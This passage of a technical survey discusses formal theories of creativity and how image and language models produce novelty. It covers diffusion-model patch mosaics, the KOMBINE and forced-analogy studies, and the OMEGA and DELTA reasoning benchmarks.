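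If R is broad enough, every discovery is exploration, and if R is narrow enough, almost every discovery is a transformation. Johnson's *Search and notions of creativity* describes a program that searches for melodies, defined as sequences of notes in one key. When somebody asks about melodies that change key halfway, the programmer widens the definition, and then another exception comes up. Johnson also borrows a scale from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes what is actual from what is historically, biologically, physically and logically possible. A flying horse is physically possible in some form but biologically impossible. A meat-eating horse is biologically possible, but history never produced the conditions for one. Everything people make is physically possible, so at that level they only explore, though the same act may move the boundary of a narrower level.

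Wiggins's best answer is that the analyst cannot choose R, because R must be external to the individual creator and, he supposes, agreed among the people who work in the field. This rules out a description invented afterwards to make a discovery look more impressive. But agreement among chemists about the molecules they had already drawn would not settle whether "open chains only" was a rule or a habit, because both descriptions fit all of those molecules. They differ only about the molecules at issue, which nobody had yet proposed.

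Ritchie's version solves a smaller problem, which is that the space depends on how its rules are worded. It replaces written rules with a function that gives each item an acceptability score between 0 and 1, because whether a text is a proper story, for instance, is a matter of degree. Two differently worded sets of rules that give every item the same score then define the same space. But somebody still has to supply the scores, and Ritchie's definition counts any change in them as a transformation, even if it affects only one item. He remarks that people who think of transformation as radical may want a stronger definition.

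R is harder to identify for a generative model than for chemists, who agree on their rules with colleagues. The experimenter has to choose between the rules of the field and the rules the model seems to follow, and an output can break the model's usual patterns without breaking any rule of chemistry. The best safeguard is to write R down before looking at any output, which is easier for a programming language or a board game than for poetry.

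### Science as a graph

Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025), in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, try to measure how much a change of rule matters. They combine Boden's account with Thomas Kuhn's, in which scientists spend long periods solving puzzles within a shared framework that a scientific revolution occasionally overturns. They model a conceptual space as a graph whose nodes are constraints, with an arrow from each constraint to any broader one it depends on. The arrows never form a loop. Constraints that depend on no others are axioms, and the rest are rules.

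They define the transformative potential of a node as the number of nodes that depend on it, directly or through others. They then prove that the node with the highest potential must be an axiom. Suppose it were a rule, r. Since r is not an axiom, it depends on some other node, u. Then r and everything that depends on r also depend on u. So u has at least one more dependent than r, which contradicts the assumption that r has the highest potential.

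The proof is correct, but its result holds for any graph of this type and follows almost directly from the definition of an axiom. It shows only that some axiom has the most dependents. An axiom with no dependents has a potential of zero, lower than that of many rules. The count also treats all dependents alike, so it does not measure how much each would have to change.

Their historical cases give a better idea of what the graph is for. In Newton's mechanics, space and time are absolute, and the momentum of a body is p = mv, its mass times its velocity. Einstein replaced the axioms with two others: the speed of light, c, is constant, and the laws of physics take the same form for all observers in uniform motion. The momentum rule then had to become

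p = mv / √(1 − v²/c²)

At a tenth of the speed of light, the relativistic formula gives a momentum half a percent higher than the Newtonian one, and at nine-tenths it gives more than twice as much. Schapiro and colleagues describe the move from Earth-centred to Sun-centred astronomy in the same way, and also the discovery of geometries in which parallel lines behave differently from Euclid's. They try to explain why these results had such wide effects, not to reconstruct how the scientists reached them.

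The graph also depends on how the constraints are worded. In their definition, one constraint depends on another if everything that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. If we write the chain rule in chemistry as "the carbon atoms form an open chain", it does not depend on the rule about four bonds, because one can draw an open chain with the wrong number of bonds, so it is an axiom. If we write it as "the atoms have the right number of bonds and the carbons form an open chain", it depends on the four-bond rule and is no longer an axiom. Both graphs allow exactly the same molecules. The theorem also covers only changes to existing nodes, so Kekulé's step, which removes one, falls under the extensions that the researchers leave for later.

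Schapiro and colleagues suggest using the theory with language models. A system would build the graph of a field from its literature and collect the field's open problems, and a language model would then propose an idea together with the altered graph. The idea would count as transformative in their sense only if the altered node had many dependents in a graph drawn up beforehand. I think that test is enough for a pure proposal, but a model that has really changed an axiom should also rework what depends on it. If its output states that the speed of light is constant but still calculates momentum as p = mv, it has changed one statement without revising the physics that depends on it. Schapiro and colleagues think the approach may suit formal fields such as mathematics and computer science best.

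### A learner that changes its hypothesis

Another solution is to let the creator's own beliefs define the space. Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso (2024) do this in *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* using formal learning theory, a branch of mathematics that began with E. Mark Gold's work in 1967 and studies what a learner could work out from an endless supply of examples. In their illustration, a customer tells a record-shop assistant about "grey music", a genre he has never heard of. She never defines it and only names songs, beginning with "Le Freak" by Chic. After each song, the assistant may revise his idea of what grey music is.

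The theory calls any such learner a scientist. Formally, a scientist M is a function that takes a finite sequence of examples, σ, and returns a hypothesis, which is a program that picks out a set of items. That set is the scientist's current conceptual space. A further item a is transformative for this scientist at this moment if

M(σ followed by a) ≠ M(σ)

A transformative item makes the scientist change the hypothesis. If the assistant has decided that grey music is disco and the customer then names a folk song, the song is probably transformative for the assistant. It might not be for another assistant who had guessed more broadly.

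Espírito Santo and colleagues use this to test the common assumption that transformation needs novelty, where an item is novel if it is not among the examples so far. They prove that novelty is not sufficient, because a scientist who always gives the same hypothesis will ignore any new item. It is not necessary either, because a scientist whose hypothesis depends only on the number of examples heard will change it even when the customer repeats a song. Novelty is necessary, however, for scientists who ignore order and repetition, since a repeated song leaves their set of examples unchanged. These are simple results about unrealistic learners, but they separate novelty from transformation, which people tend to conflate when they ask whether a model can go beyond its data.

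The definition compares programs, so it also counts changes that leave the space the same. A scientist who adds a note about his confidence to the hypothesis produces a new program each time, even if it picks out the same songs. The researchers leave to future work a version that compares the sets themselves. That version matters for generative models because nearly every training step alters the parameters slightly. If we treat training as the scientist and the parameters as the hypothesis, nearly every example would be transformative, including duplicates.

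The sensible test is therefore to compare what the model accepts before and after it sees the evidence. One could ask it to judge a fixed list of structures, show it data that the accepted structures cannot explain, and ask again. A deployed chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed during a conversation, so any change would have to come from the text of the conversation. The training data of today's models all includes benzene, so the test would need an invented science or a model trained without the real science.

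Two difficulties remain. First, the customer can never be certain from a finite number of suggested songs that the assistant has understood the genre exactly, and an experimenter who studies a model's outputs is in the same position. Second, as Espírito Santo and colleagues acknowledge, we can tell transformation from well-prepared exploration only by fixing when the exploration began. If we choose a point before pre-training, a model that learns about rings from a textbook undergoes a transformation, but if we choose a point afterwards, the same model is exploring when it proposes a ring. The classification therefore still depends on how we describe the case, including which starting point we choose.

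### Doing without rules

More recently, Luke and Cronin dropped R altogether in *Transformation Is All You Need*. They argue that Kekulé was unlikely to see benzene because it was too unusual, and that it "was not invalid" to him. In their model, each creator has a topology, which gives the probability of finding any item next, given the items found so far. Transformation means switching to a different topology, typically after getting stuck, so that unlikely items become likely. They think this happens all the time in ordinary life, as when a golf teacher tells a pupil to hold the club like a bird. They also think researchers have neglected it. Of 755 papers at the main computational creativity conference from 2010 to 2025, they found only 37 that discussed transformational creativity in any depth.

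This version is the easiest to apply to a generative model, which already assigns probabilities to what comes next. An experimenter could estimate how often a model finds a certain kind of solution, change something, and measure again. A rise from one success in a billion attempts to one in a hundred would be a large change of topology, and nobody would need to decide whether the solution had been against the rules. But a helpful hint in the prompt can produce such a rise, so the definition will count many changes that few people would call transformational. It also drops the requirement that the idea was previously impossible, which Boden thought made the category special.

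## How image and language models recombine what they were trained on

A generative model that learned its training task perfectly could only reproduce its training examples, as a short calculation shows for diffusion models, the type behind most image generators. Real diffusion models constantly produce new pictures, so they must learn the task imperfectly, but in a way that still produces recognisable faces and shoes.

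### Why a perfect image generator would only copy

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real images, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing of the image remains. At each noise level, a neural network learns to estimate the clean image from the noisy one. To generate an image, the software starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate a clean image, moves a small step towards that estimate, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels until the noise is gone.

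Suppose a noisy image y came from one of N training images, x₁ to x_N, and we do not know which. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is a weighted average of all of them:

estimate = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

The weight wᵢ is the probability that xᵢ was the source. It is proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²), where ‖y − xᵢ‖ is the distance between y and xᵢ, and σ is the noise level. Nearby training images therefore count more than distant ones, especially when there is little noise.

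In *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models*, Chen (2026) gives an example with two training "images" that are each a single number, −1 and +1. If y is 0.2 and σ is 1, the weight of +1 is 60% and the estimate is about 0.2. If y is still 0.2 when σ has fallen to 0.3, the weight of +1 is 99% and the estimate is 0.98. Each step towards +1 raises its weight, which moves the next estimate closer to +1, until the process ends exactly on +1. With a million training photographs instead, it would end exactly on one of them.

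### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attributed the novelty to two limits on the network. Many image models use convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position. Because the filters are small, the estimate for a pixel depends only on nearby pixels (locality). Using the same filters everywhere also means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount (equivariance), so the network has no direct information about where in the picture a patch lies.

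Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible estimate under these two limits. It is the same weighted average as before, but over small patches instead of whole images. To estimate a pixel, the formula compares the patch around it with every patch of that size in the training set, from any image and any position, and averages the centre pixels of those patches, giving the closest matches the most weight. The formula needs no training and can generate pictures directly.

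Either limit alone would allow fewer new pictures. With equivariance alone, the process could only produce training images shifted sideways or up and down. With locality alone, it could combine the left eye of one face with the mouth of another, but each patch would stay in its original position. With both limits, a patch from anywhere in the training set can appear anywhere in the picture. Distant parts of the picture can match patches from different training images, so the number of possible pictures grows exponentially with picture size.

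The patches still have to fit together. Kamb and Ganguli proved that every pixel in a finished picture has the same colour as the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. In their simplest example, the training set is one all-black image and one all-white image, and patches are 3 × 3 pixels. Every pixel must then be black or white, and must have the same colour as most of the nine pixels in the patch centred on it.

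Vertical stripes pass this test if they are at least two pixels wide, because a white pixel at the edge of its stripe has six white pixels in its patch, counting itself, and three black ones. A single black pixel on white fails, and so does a black square, because each corner pixel has only four black pixels in its patch. The square passes if its corners are trimmed. Among images of 32 × 32 pixels whose edges wrap around, about 4.9 million with vertical stripes pass, as do images with other patterns.

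Except for the two plain ones, these pictures are outside both the training set and its convex hull, because averaging a black image and a white one gives only plain greys. If the two training images came from a source that makes only plain images, the stripes are also outside the support of that source's distribution, and anyone who wanted more pictures from it would call them mistakes.

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on small networks of two standard designs, trained on handwritten digits, items of clothing, faces, and small photographs of things like frogs and trucks. They gave the formula and the trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. The median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the dataset, where 1 would mean the formula predicted every pixel exactly. This is a demanding test because the theory has to predict individual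 new pictures, not just their average properties.

The only thing the formula needed from the trained networks was the patch size. The patches are large early in the process, but only about five pixels across towards the end. Pixels more than a few apart then have to become trouser leg or background without any information about how many legs the picture already has, which explains why image generators are known for drawing the wrong number of legs. The networks trained on clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs, and the formula produced the same three legs from the same noise. These pictures are also outside the training set, and presumably no distribution of real trousers would include them.

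The theory covers only convolutional networks, but most large image generators also use attention, which lets every part of an image influence every other part. For a publicly available model with attention, trained on the small photographs, the theory's median r² on 100 pictures fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that can only copy whole training images. In the largest group of pictures, the model seemed to turn the mosaic predicted by the theory into a coherent object, for instance by separating the object from a smoother background. Kamb and Ganguli have no quantitative theory of how attention does this, and this step seems to be what makes the result look like a picture of something.

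### Whether the novelty comes from the network or the data

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the design of the network. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that it comes from the images. They show that the best possible linear estimator, which has no built-in preference for nearby pixels, also relies mostly on a neighbourhood around each pixel because of how pixels correlate in image datasets. The pattern is very different on specialised datasets. A formula they built on this idea matched trained networks better than earlier formulas.

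In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) argue that neither explanation is enough. They trained several versions of the same network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and generated pictures from the same noise. Pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network, determine how large an area affects each output pixel.

| Version of the network | What it generated |
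|---|---|
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training faces |
| Three pooling layers (the usual setting) | New and fairly realistic faces |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted faces |
| Three pooling layers, fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Three pooling layers, edges that wrap around | Pictures that ignore where features belong |

The data never changed, so it alone cannot explain the results. Locality alone cannot either, because the last two versions draw on the same area per pixel as the usual one. Levine and Weiss conclude that diffusion models work well only when the errors imposed by the network's design happen to suit the kind of image it is learning. The new faces are new in the sense that they match no training image. Whether a model copies or recombines can thus depend on one setting, so it is risky to generalise about what "diffusion models" can do.

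Chen, a researcher at Google, proposes another source of imperfection. In the example with −1 and +1, the perfect estimate switches almost abruptly from one number to the other once the noise is low. Developers usually train networks with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which makes such a sharp change hard to learn. The network learns a gentler slope, so a value near the middle is pulled only weakly and ends up between −1 and +1. Chen calls this score smoothing, after the score function, the mathematical name for the pull.

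Chen found that in higher dimensions the effect of smoothing depends on direction, so it doesn't produce the blur one would expect. Realistic images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel combinations. Smoothing hardly weakens the pull towards the sheet, but it weakens the pull along the sheet towards individual training images. The generated image therefore lies on the sheet, in a gap between training examples. In the one-dimensional case, new outputs lie inside the convex hull of the training data, but on a curved sheet they may lie outside it. This raises again the dispute between Balestriero and colleagues and Bonnasse-Gahot about whether one may straighten the curve first.

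Smoothing and patch mosaics produce different kinds of novelty. If the training set is one black and one white image, smoothing alone would give shades of grey, while patch mosaics give stripes. Real models may well do both. The evidence for mosaics is stronger so far, since Kamb and Ganguli predicted individual pictures generated by networks trained on real images, whereas Chen describes his work as an initial effort and illustrates it with very small networks.

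In Creative Bloq's *Google thinks maths proves its AI is genuinely creative… but is it?*, the journalist Tom May accepts Chen's mathematics but objects to the word "creative". Monet painted Rouen Cathedral about thirty times because he wanted to know how changing light affected it, and a model that settles between two training images has no such motive. Boden made a similar complaint about DeepDream. The objection is fair, but it doesn't refute Chen's main claim, because he uses "creativity" to mean generating new data instead of memorising.

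*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) extends the patch theory to models that work with tokens instead of continuous pixel values. The noise replaces tokens with random ones, and the weight of a training patch depends on how many of its tokens differ from those in the noisy patch. The researchers trained networks on 5,000 small photographs with only eight possible values per pixel. The networks' most likely value matched the formula's 92% of the time for 3 × 3 patches, but only 82% for 7 × 7 patches.

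The likely reason is that the training data cover a much smaller share of the possible large patches than of the possible small ones. With eight values per pixel, there are about 134 million possible 3 × 3 patches and about 10⁴⁴ possible 7 × 7 patches, but 5,000 photographs contain only some five million patches of either size. Even the closest training example is usually a poor match for a large patch, so the network's output depends on how it generalises.

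Bechara and colleagues saw this most clearly in masked diffusion, which blanks out tokens instead of scrambling them. The ideal prediction there comes from looking up training patches that match every visible token, and it is undefined if no patch matches. Trained networks still make a prediction in that case, and a formula that also counts near matches described them much better. This theory too excludes attention, so it does not yet apply to language models, although the same problem arises whenever someone gives them a sentence that is not in the training text.

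### Choosing the punchline first

A language model that had learned its training text perfectly would also copy it. Given the opening of a training document, it would produce the rest. Barmina and colleagues found that real models usually don't do this, but it is hard to say what they do instead because their training text runs to trillions of words.

Nagarajan and colleagues therefore built small puzzles in which they knew every valid answer. The puzzle with two "siblings" and their shared "parent" is modeled on riddles such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." "Sneakers" connects shoes and spies, which otherwise have little to do with each other. It comes last in the riddle, but whoever makes up the riddle has to think of it first. Likewise, the model has to output the two siblings before the parent.

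In a second combinational puzzle, the model must find three nodes in the hidden network that are all linked to one another. The two exploratory puzzles need no stored network. In these, the model writes a scrambled list of links that can be reordered to form a single closed loop or a single line. For example, (2,1), (4,2), (1,4) rearranges to 1→4→2→1. The model gets credit only for new ways of scrambling, so changing the numbers does not help. Because the experimenters wrote the rules, the conceptual space is known.

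A model's score is the share of its outputs that are valid, new and distinct. Models trained with the usual method, next-token prediction, score badly, and the sibling puzzle shows why. When the model has to predict the parent in training, it has already seen both siblings, so it only needs to find the node linked to both. It learns this shortcut quickly, and then nothing in training rewards it for choosing a parent before it generates the siblings.

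Without a plan, the model has to learn directly which siblings can follow each other. If there are 10 parents with 100 children each, a model that picks the parent first needs to learn only 1,000 links between parents and children, while a model that goes straight from sibling to sibling has to learn 99,000 ordered pairs. Next-token training can still succeed with enough data, but with less data it tends to memorise examples. Across the puzzles, repeating training examples usually lowered the score more than producing nonsense or repeating the same new answer.

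Multi-token training removes the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues combined ordinary training with a version that makes the model predict the whole answer at once from the prompt, with placeholders where the earlier tokens would be. This raised a two-billion-parameter model's score on the combinational puzzles nearly fivefold. A small diffusion model for text, which also works on all the tokens together, scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size. But the placeholder method is hard to optimise, and small models gained little or nothing from it.

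They also changed the source of randomness, which is normally the sampling of each token. In seed-conditioning, each training example begins with a string of random characters, and the model receives new random strings at test time. Even when the software always picked the most probable token, so that the seed was the only source of randomness, the outputs were varied and often valid. Longer seeds worked better. Ordinary temperature sampling without seeds scored almost zero with the two-billion-parameter model, because the model kept producing the same few answers.

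It is surprising that this works, because the seeds are unrelated to the examples they precede. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that a seed lets the model commit to one plan at the start instead of keeping many possible plans open at every step, but say they do not fully understand the effect. In some of the small-model experiments, the advantage of seeds over temperature sampling depended on a common setting that restricts sampling to the 50 most likely tokens. Seeds did not help diffusion models. On a real task, summarising news articles, multi-token training made the summaries from larger models only slightly more diverse.

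These puzzles are designed so that the novelty is inside the support, and the experiments leave out reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, both standard in today's leading models. With written reasoning, a model can write "sneakers" in its notes before it writes the riddle, but Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that this would be an efficient way to get variety, because the model might have to write out an enormous number of candidates.

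### Connecting a blue whale to a mattress

A benchmark called KOMBINE tests combination with real concepts. It comes from Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, whose 2026 revision covers 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The benchmark draws random pairs of well-known things from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and sets three tasks:

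- **Association:** link the two with a chain of true statements. One model got from radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent", which is a tribute to Vincent van Gogh, who painted *The Starry Night*.
- **Analogy:** find a series of relations that holds for both, then use it to invent something. One model noted that barnacles live on a blue whale's skin much as dust mites live in a mattress cover, and turned the vacuum cleaner into a drone that grooms whales.
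- **Blending:** find an abstract description that fits both, then merge them into a new concept. From Adam Smith and bacteria, one model made a "market colony", in which local signals produce order without central control.

An answer must first be valid. For example, a single false statement in a chain reduces all its scores to zero. Valid answers get a score for surprise, the average distance in meaning between the things they connect, and one for originality, their distance from the most similar answers that others gave to the same item. For analogies and blends, three language models also judge the invention. When the models were unanimous, people agreed with them 75% of the time.

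Schapiro and colleagues gave the same tasks to 75 adults whom they recruited online, after removing participants who appeared to have used AI.

| Task | Valid answers, average of 35 models | Valid answers, people |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 59.0% | 22.1% |
| Analogy | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Blending | 43.4% | 12.8% |

The people scored below nearly every model on every task, which fits the earlier guess that language models should be good at combination. The models' lead was largest on association, where it helps to know an obscure fact about a song. But the participants were ordinary adults doing online tasks, not scientists or artists. Skipped items counted as zero, and the language models that judged the answers may have favoured ones that read like their own.

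Everyone found blending hardest because the shared abstraction was difficult to find. Once a model had found one, it described a coherent blend 97% of the time. For photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous carbohydrate matrix with air pockets made by living gas exchange. This fits bread but not photosynthesis, because gas exchange does not make the air spaces in a leaf.

One in five of the models' inventions also shared at least two properties with another model's invention for the same pair. When the pair was opera and documentary film, one model proposed "testimony opera" and another "docu-opera". Both included archival footage and took their melodies from recorded speech. Models from the same company were 2.3 times as likely to overlap in this way as models from different companies. An idea that looks original to one user may therefore be one that several chatbots would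 suggest to other users.

KOMBINE does not establish that any answer is outside the training data in any of the four senses discussed earlier. Its originality score compares answers with other answers, and nobody searched the training text. Because the pairs are random, it is unlikely that anyone has already connected the two things, so Schapiro and colleagues place the novelty somewhere between P-creative and H-creative. The individual links in an association have to be true, and a model will usually have learned them from its training text, but the chain they form may be new.

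### Combination and compositional generalisation

Machine learning researchers call the ability to handle new arrangements of known parts compositional generalisation. For example, someone who understands "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" will understand "jump twice" on first hearing it. Schapiro and colleagues think combinational creativity overlaps with this ability more in some tasks than in others. Association resembles productivity, the ability to handle longer sequences than those in training, because its chains are often longer than the connections a model has learned. Analogy resembles systematicity, the ability to use known parts and rules in new arrangements. Blending overlaps least, since the blend should have properties that neither source has.

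Compositional generalisation and creative combination differ mainly in what counts as success. A test of compositional generalisation can have one right answer, because the meaning of "jump twice" follows from its parts, but there is no one right way to combine a blue whale and a mattress. A creative combination also has to be unfamiliar, and "jump twice" is an ordinary phrase. In Boden's terms, a model that gets it right has shown only that it knows the grammar, so a model can pass every compositional test without producing an interesting idea. The composition problems in OMEGA have definite answers, which makes them more like "jump twice" than like the whale and the mattress.

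The two abilities are still connected, because a model that could not combine known parts reliably would rarely produce a valid combination. If each link in a four-link chain is correct 88% of the time, independently of the others, only 60% of the chains are entirely correct. Better compositional ability would raise that figure, but it would not help the model choose a more interesting chain.

### Forcing a distant analogy

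Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, tested whether people and models produce better ideas when they have to combine unrelated things. The classic success story is Velcro, which the Swiss engineer George de Mestral based on burrs that stuck to his dog's fur on a hike in 1941.

The researchers asked 140 people and seven language models to invent new features for ten everyday products, such as a backpack, a sofa or a car. In one condition, each product came with a randomly chosen source of inspiration, such as an octopus, a cactus or a symphony orchestra, and the inventor had to transfer one of its properties to the product. In the other condition, the inventor identified an unmet need of the product's users and proposed a solution. One of the models, o3, then rewrote all 2,800 ideas in the same plain style, so that raters could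 not easily tell who had written them. About 900 people rated the ideas from 1 to 5, with roughly ten ratings per idea.

Random inspiration raised the average originality of the human ideas from 2.57 to 2.93. The models scored higher than people in both conditions, but random inspiration did not significantly raise their average score. The two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged about 3.8 with random inspiration. Perhaps people tend to stick with what a product already does, while the models draw on distant subjects anyway. Liu and colleagues could not test this because they looked only at the finished ideas.

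Both people and models had more original ideas when the product and its source were further apart in meaning. The researchers estimated this distance by comparing the Wikipedia articles for each pair. Pairing a sneaker with a sofa mostly led to more cushioning, while pairing a car with an octopus led one person to a car that walks on eight tentacles. Forced analogies improved the two best models' scores by 0.12 points in the more distant half of the pairs and by 0.24 in the most distant tenth. So the method can help strong models too, but they need more distant pairs than people do.

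People and models also took different things from the source object. Given a pickle and a car, many people suggested bumpy, pickle-green paint, while a model suggested paint containing tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches. Liu scored all 1,400 forced analogies for how far they transferred a mechanism rather than an appearance, and the models' ideas clustered near the mechanism end. Only one person did this scoring, but it fits the ratings. The most original tenth of the human ideas matched the models' best on originality but scored 0.81 points lower on usefulness. One of these human ideas, a green desk that smells of vinegar and leaks juice when squeezed, got 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness. Boden's definition of creativity requires value as well as novelty, so the models did better by that definition.

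Lack of effort may not be the whole explanation. Models told to answer like a lazy person gave shorter answers but still transferred mechanisms. When told to answer like an artist attentive to appearances, they came up with pickle-green cars. Liu and colleagues suggest that people know pickles mainly from seeing and eating them, while language models know them from text, which contains more about how pickling works.

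The raters judged whether an idea was unexpected to them, but nobody checked whether it was already in the models' training text. One model suggested a cactus-inspired backpack that collects water from the air with tiny spines. Engineers had been studying water collectors modelled on cactus spines for years before these models existed, so the model may have needed to add little more than the backpack.

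## The three kinds turned into training and test sets: OMEGA and DELTA

Human or AI raters have to judge whether someone has combined a blue whale and a mattress well. Mathematics problems allow a stricter test because they have right answers that software can check. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) bases such a test on Boden's three kinds of creativity, each of which determines how the test problems differ from the training problems. A later benchmark, DELTA, does the same for computer programs.

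### How OMEGA separates training from testing

OMEGA has 40 templates covering arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic puzzles. Each template is a program that can generate any number of problems of one type and compute their answers. The problems come in levels of complexity, which for matrix problems depend on the number of rows.

In the exploratory test, the model trains on levels 1 and 2 of a template and is tested on higher levels of the same template. For matrices, it trains on 3 and 4 rows and is tested on 6. The method stays the same but takes more steps.

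In the compositional test, the model learns two skills from separate problems and then needs both at once. For example, it trains on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers (for 21385 and 2961 it is 329) and on finding the roots of polynomials. The test then asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1, but applying the two skills one after the other does not find it. The first polynomial's only real root is 1 and the second's are 2 and −2, so someone who compared these roots would conclude that the polynomials have no common factor.

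In the transformative test, the model learns a familiar tactic and then gets problems of the same type on which that tactic fails or becomes very laborious. One training problem asks how many five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. The familiar tactic is to split the words into cases by the number of c's. There are 40 words with three c's, 60 with two and 30 with one, for a total of 130. The test problem asks for the number of words of length n, given n − 1 copies of each of three letters. The number of cases now grows with n, but the words can be counted without splitting them into cases. Unlimited copies would give 3ⁿ words, and the limit rules out only the three that repeat a single letter throughout, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

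### What reinforcement learning taught the model

Sun and colleagues applied RL to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, with 1,000 training problems per experiment. The trained model did well on the exploratory test in some subjects. On logic puzzles that ask who lives in which house, the model started at 30%, and training raised its score by 61 points on new puzzles of the trained complexity and by 53 points on harder ones. In geometry it started below 15% and gained 31 points at the trained complexity, but only 8 on harder problems.

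The gains also disappeared as problems got harder. On greatest common divisor problems, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%. Even after training on levels 1 to 4, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%.

Leading models of early 2025, such as o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed a similar decline without any extra training, from near 100% accuracy on the simplest problems towards zero on the most complex. One type of problem asks for the number of ways to distribute letters among boxes. At level 6 the models failed in dozens of attempts, although a short program solves such a problem in about a thousand steps, which would easily fit in a single answer. As matrix problems grew, wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1, another leading model, contained less calculation and more guessing. Some of these failures therefore look more like a lack of persistence than of skill.

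Composition was much harder to teach. In one experiment, the model was trained on two separate skills. Its accuracy at counting the regions formed by rotating the diagonals of a polygon rose by nearly 70 points from 13%, and its accuracy at calculating how often a pattern turns up in random words rose from 6% to 22%. On the composed problem, counting the rectangles inside a regular 12-sided polygon, accuracy rose from 5% to 20%. This was among the best results. Accuracy on most compositions improved very little, and on the polynomial divisors it didn't improve at all.

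When Sun and colleagues replaced both skills in that experiment with unrelated ones, the gain on the rectangles disappeared. They conclude that RL can promote composition only when the skills are closely related. The evidence is thin, because each compositional test set has only 20 to 50 problems. A 15-point gain means solving three to eight more problems, and the 6-point gains seen elsewhere mean solving one to three more.

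The model did worst on the transformative test, with accuracy often at 0% after training. The one notable gain, 10 points, was on geometry problems with a chain of circles, each larger than the last by the same factor. The intended insight is to spot the factor and skip most of the construction. The researchers read the model's solutions and found that it still used the naive method and succeeded only on simple variants. OMEGA's example has only five circles, so their radii can be worked out one at a time.

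For matrix rank (the number of independent rows in a matrix), the model trained on matrices of arbitrary numbers, for which the standard method is Gaussian elimination, a long series of row operations. Training raised its accuracy on these by 56 percentage points. The transformative items used matrices with a 1 wherever the row number plus the column number is even, and a 0 everywhere else. Such a matrix has only two different rows, however large it is, so its rank is 2. The model solved 70% of these items before training and 40% after.

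### A quintic with a known solution

One of OMEGA's transformative items shows what the label measures. The training problems are polynomial equations such as

−36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0

The familiar tactic is the rational root theorem, which says that any root that is a fraction must have a numerator that divides 240 and a denominator that divides 36. Trying the candidates gives 5, 3 and −4/9. The test item is

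x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

Here the theorem allows only 1, 2 and 4 and their negatives, and none of them works. General methods for exact solutions stop at the fourth power, so a fifth-power equation needs some special feature. The trick is to substitute x = t − 2/t. When one multiplies everything out, all the middle terms cancel and leave

t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4

Writing u for t⁵ and multiplying by u turns this into a quadratic:

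u² − 4u − 32 = (u − 8)(u + 4) = 0

Taking u = 8 gives t = 8^(1/5). Then 2/t is 4^(1/5), because 32/8 is 4, so

x = 8^(1/5) − 4^(1/5) ≈ 1.516 − 1.320 = 0.196

The other solution, u = −4, gives the same x, which is the equation's only real root. (OMEGA's published hint says that the substitution leads to a quadratic in t². It should say t⁵.)

This equation is an example of de Moivre's quintic, x⁵ + 5ax³ + 5a²x + b = 0, with a = 2 and b = −4. Textbooks cover the substitution that solves it, so the method was probably in a model's pre-training data, though it is missing from the fine-tuning problems. A model that solved the equation might have recognised its form and recalled the substitution. If only a decimal answer were needed, the model could instead use Newton's method, which is taught in calculus courses. One step from a guess of 0.2 gives 0.1962.

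A transformative test item in OMEGA measures whether a model switches tactics when the one it has just practised stops working. That ability is useful, and the near-zero scores are informative because the model mostly failed even to pick a tactic that people have known for centuries. But solving the quintic would not transform anything in Boden's sense. Every step obeys the ordinary rules of algebra, so in Wiggins's terms T may change but R does not.

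The items also vary in how much of a switch they need. For one item, the model practises integrating by first multiplying out an expression and then integrating term by term. The test asks for the integral of

(1 + x + x² + x³ + x⁴)(1 − x + x² − x³ + x⁴)

The intended insight is that all the odd powers cancel, leaving x⁸ + x⁶ + x⁴ + x² + 1. But the practised tactic of multiplying out the brackets gives the same expression without that insight, so success here would be weaker evidence than success on the quintic.

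### Puzzles in an invented language

Sun, Cao and colleagues, whose team overlaps with OMEGA's, introduced DELTA in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). They wanted some problems that could not have been in the pre-training text, so they adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a string of coloured tape. The team turned the game into a small programming language, inventing the syntax and writing new puzzles. One kind of instruction removes a colour from the front of the tape and directs the robot according to that colour, and another adds a colour to the end.

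In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red (BRRR). Qwen3-4B-Instruct, another small Alibaba model, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Standard RL did not help because it rewarded only programs that passed every test case, and the model produced none.

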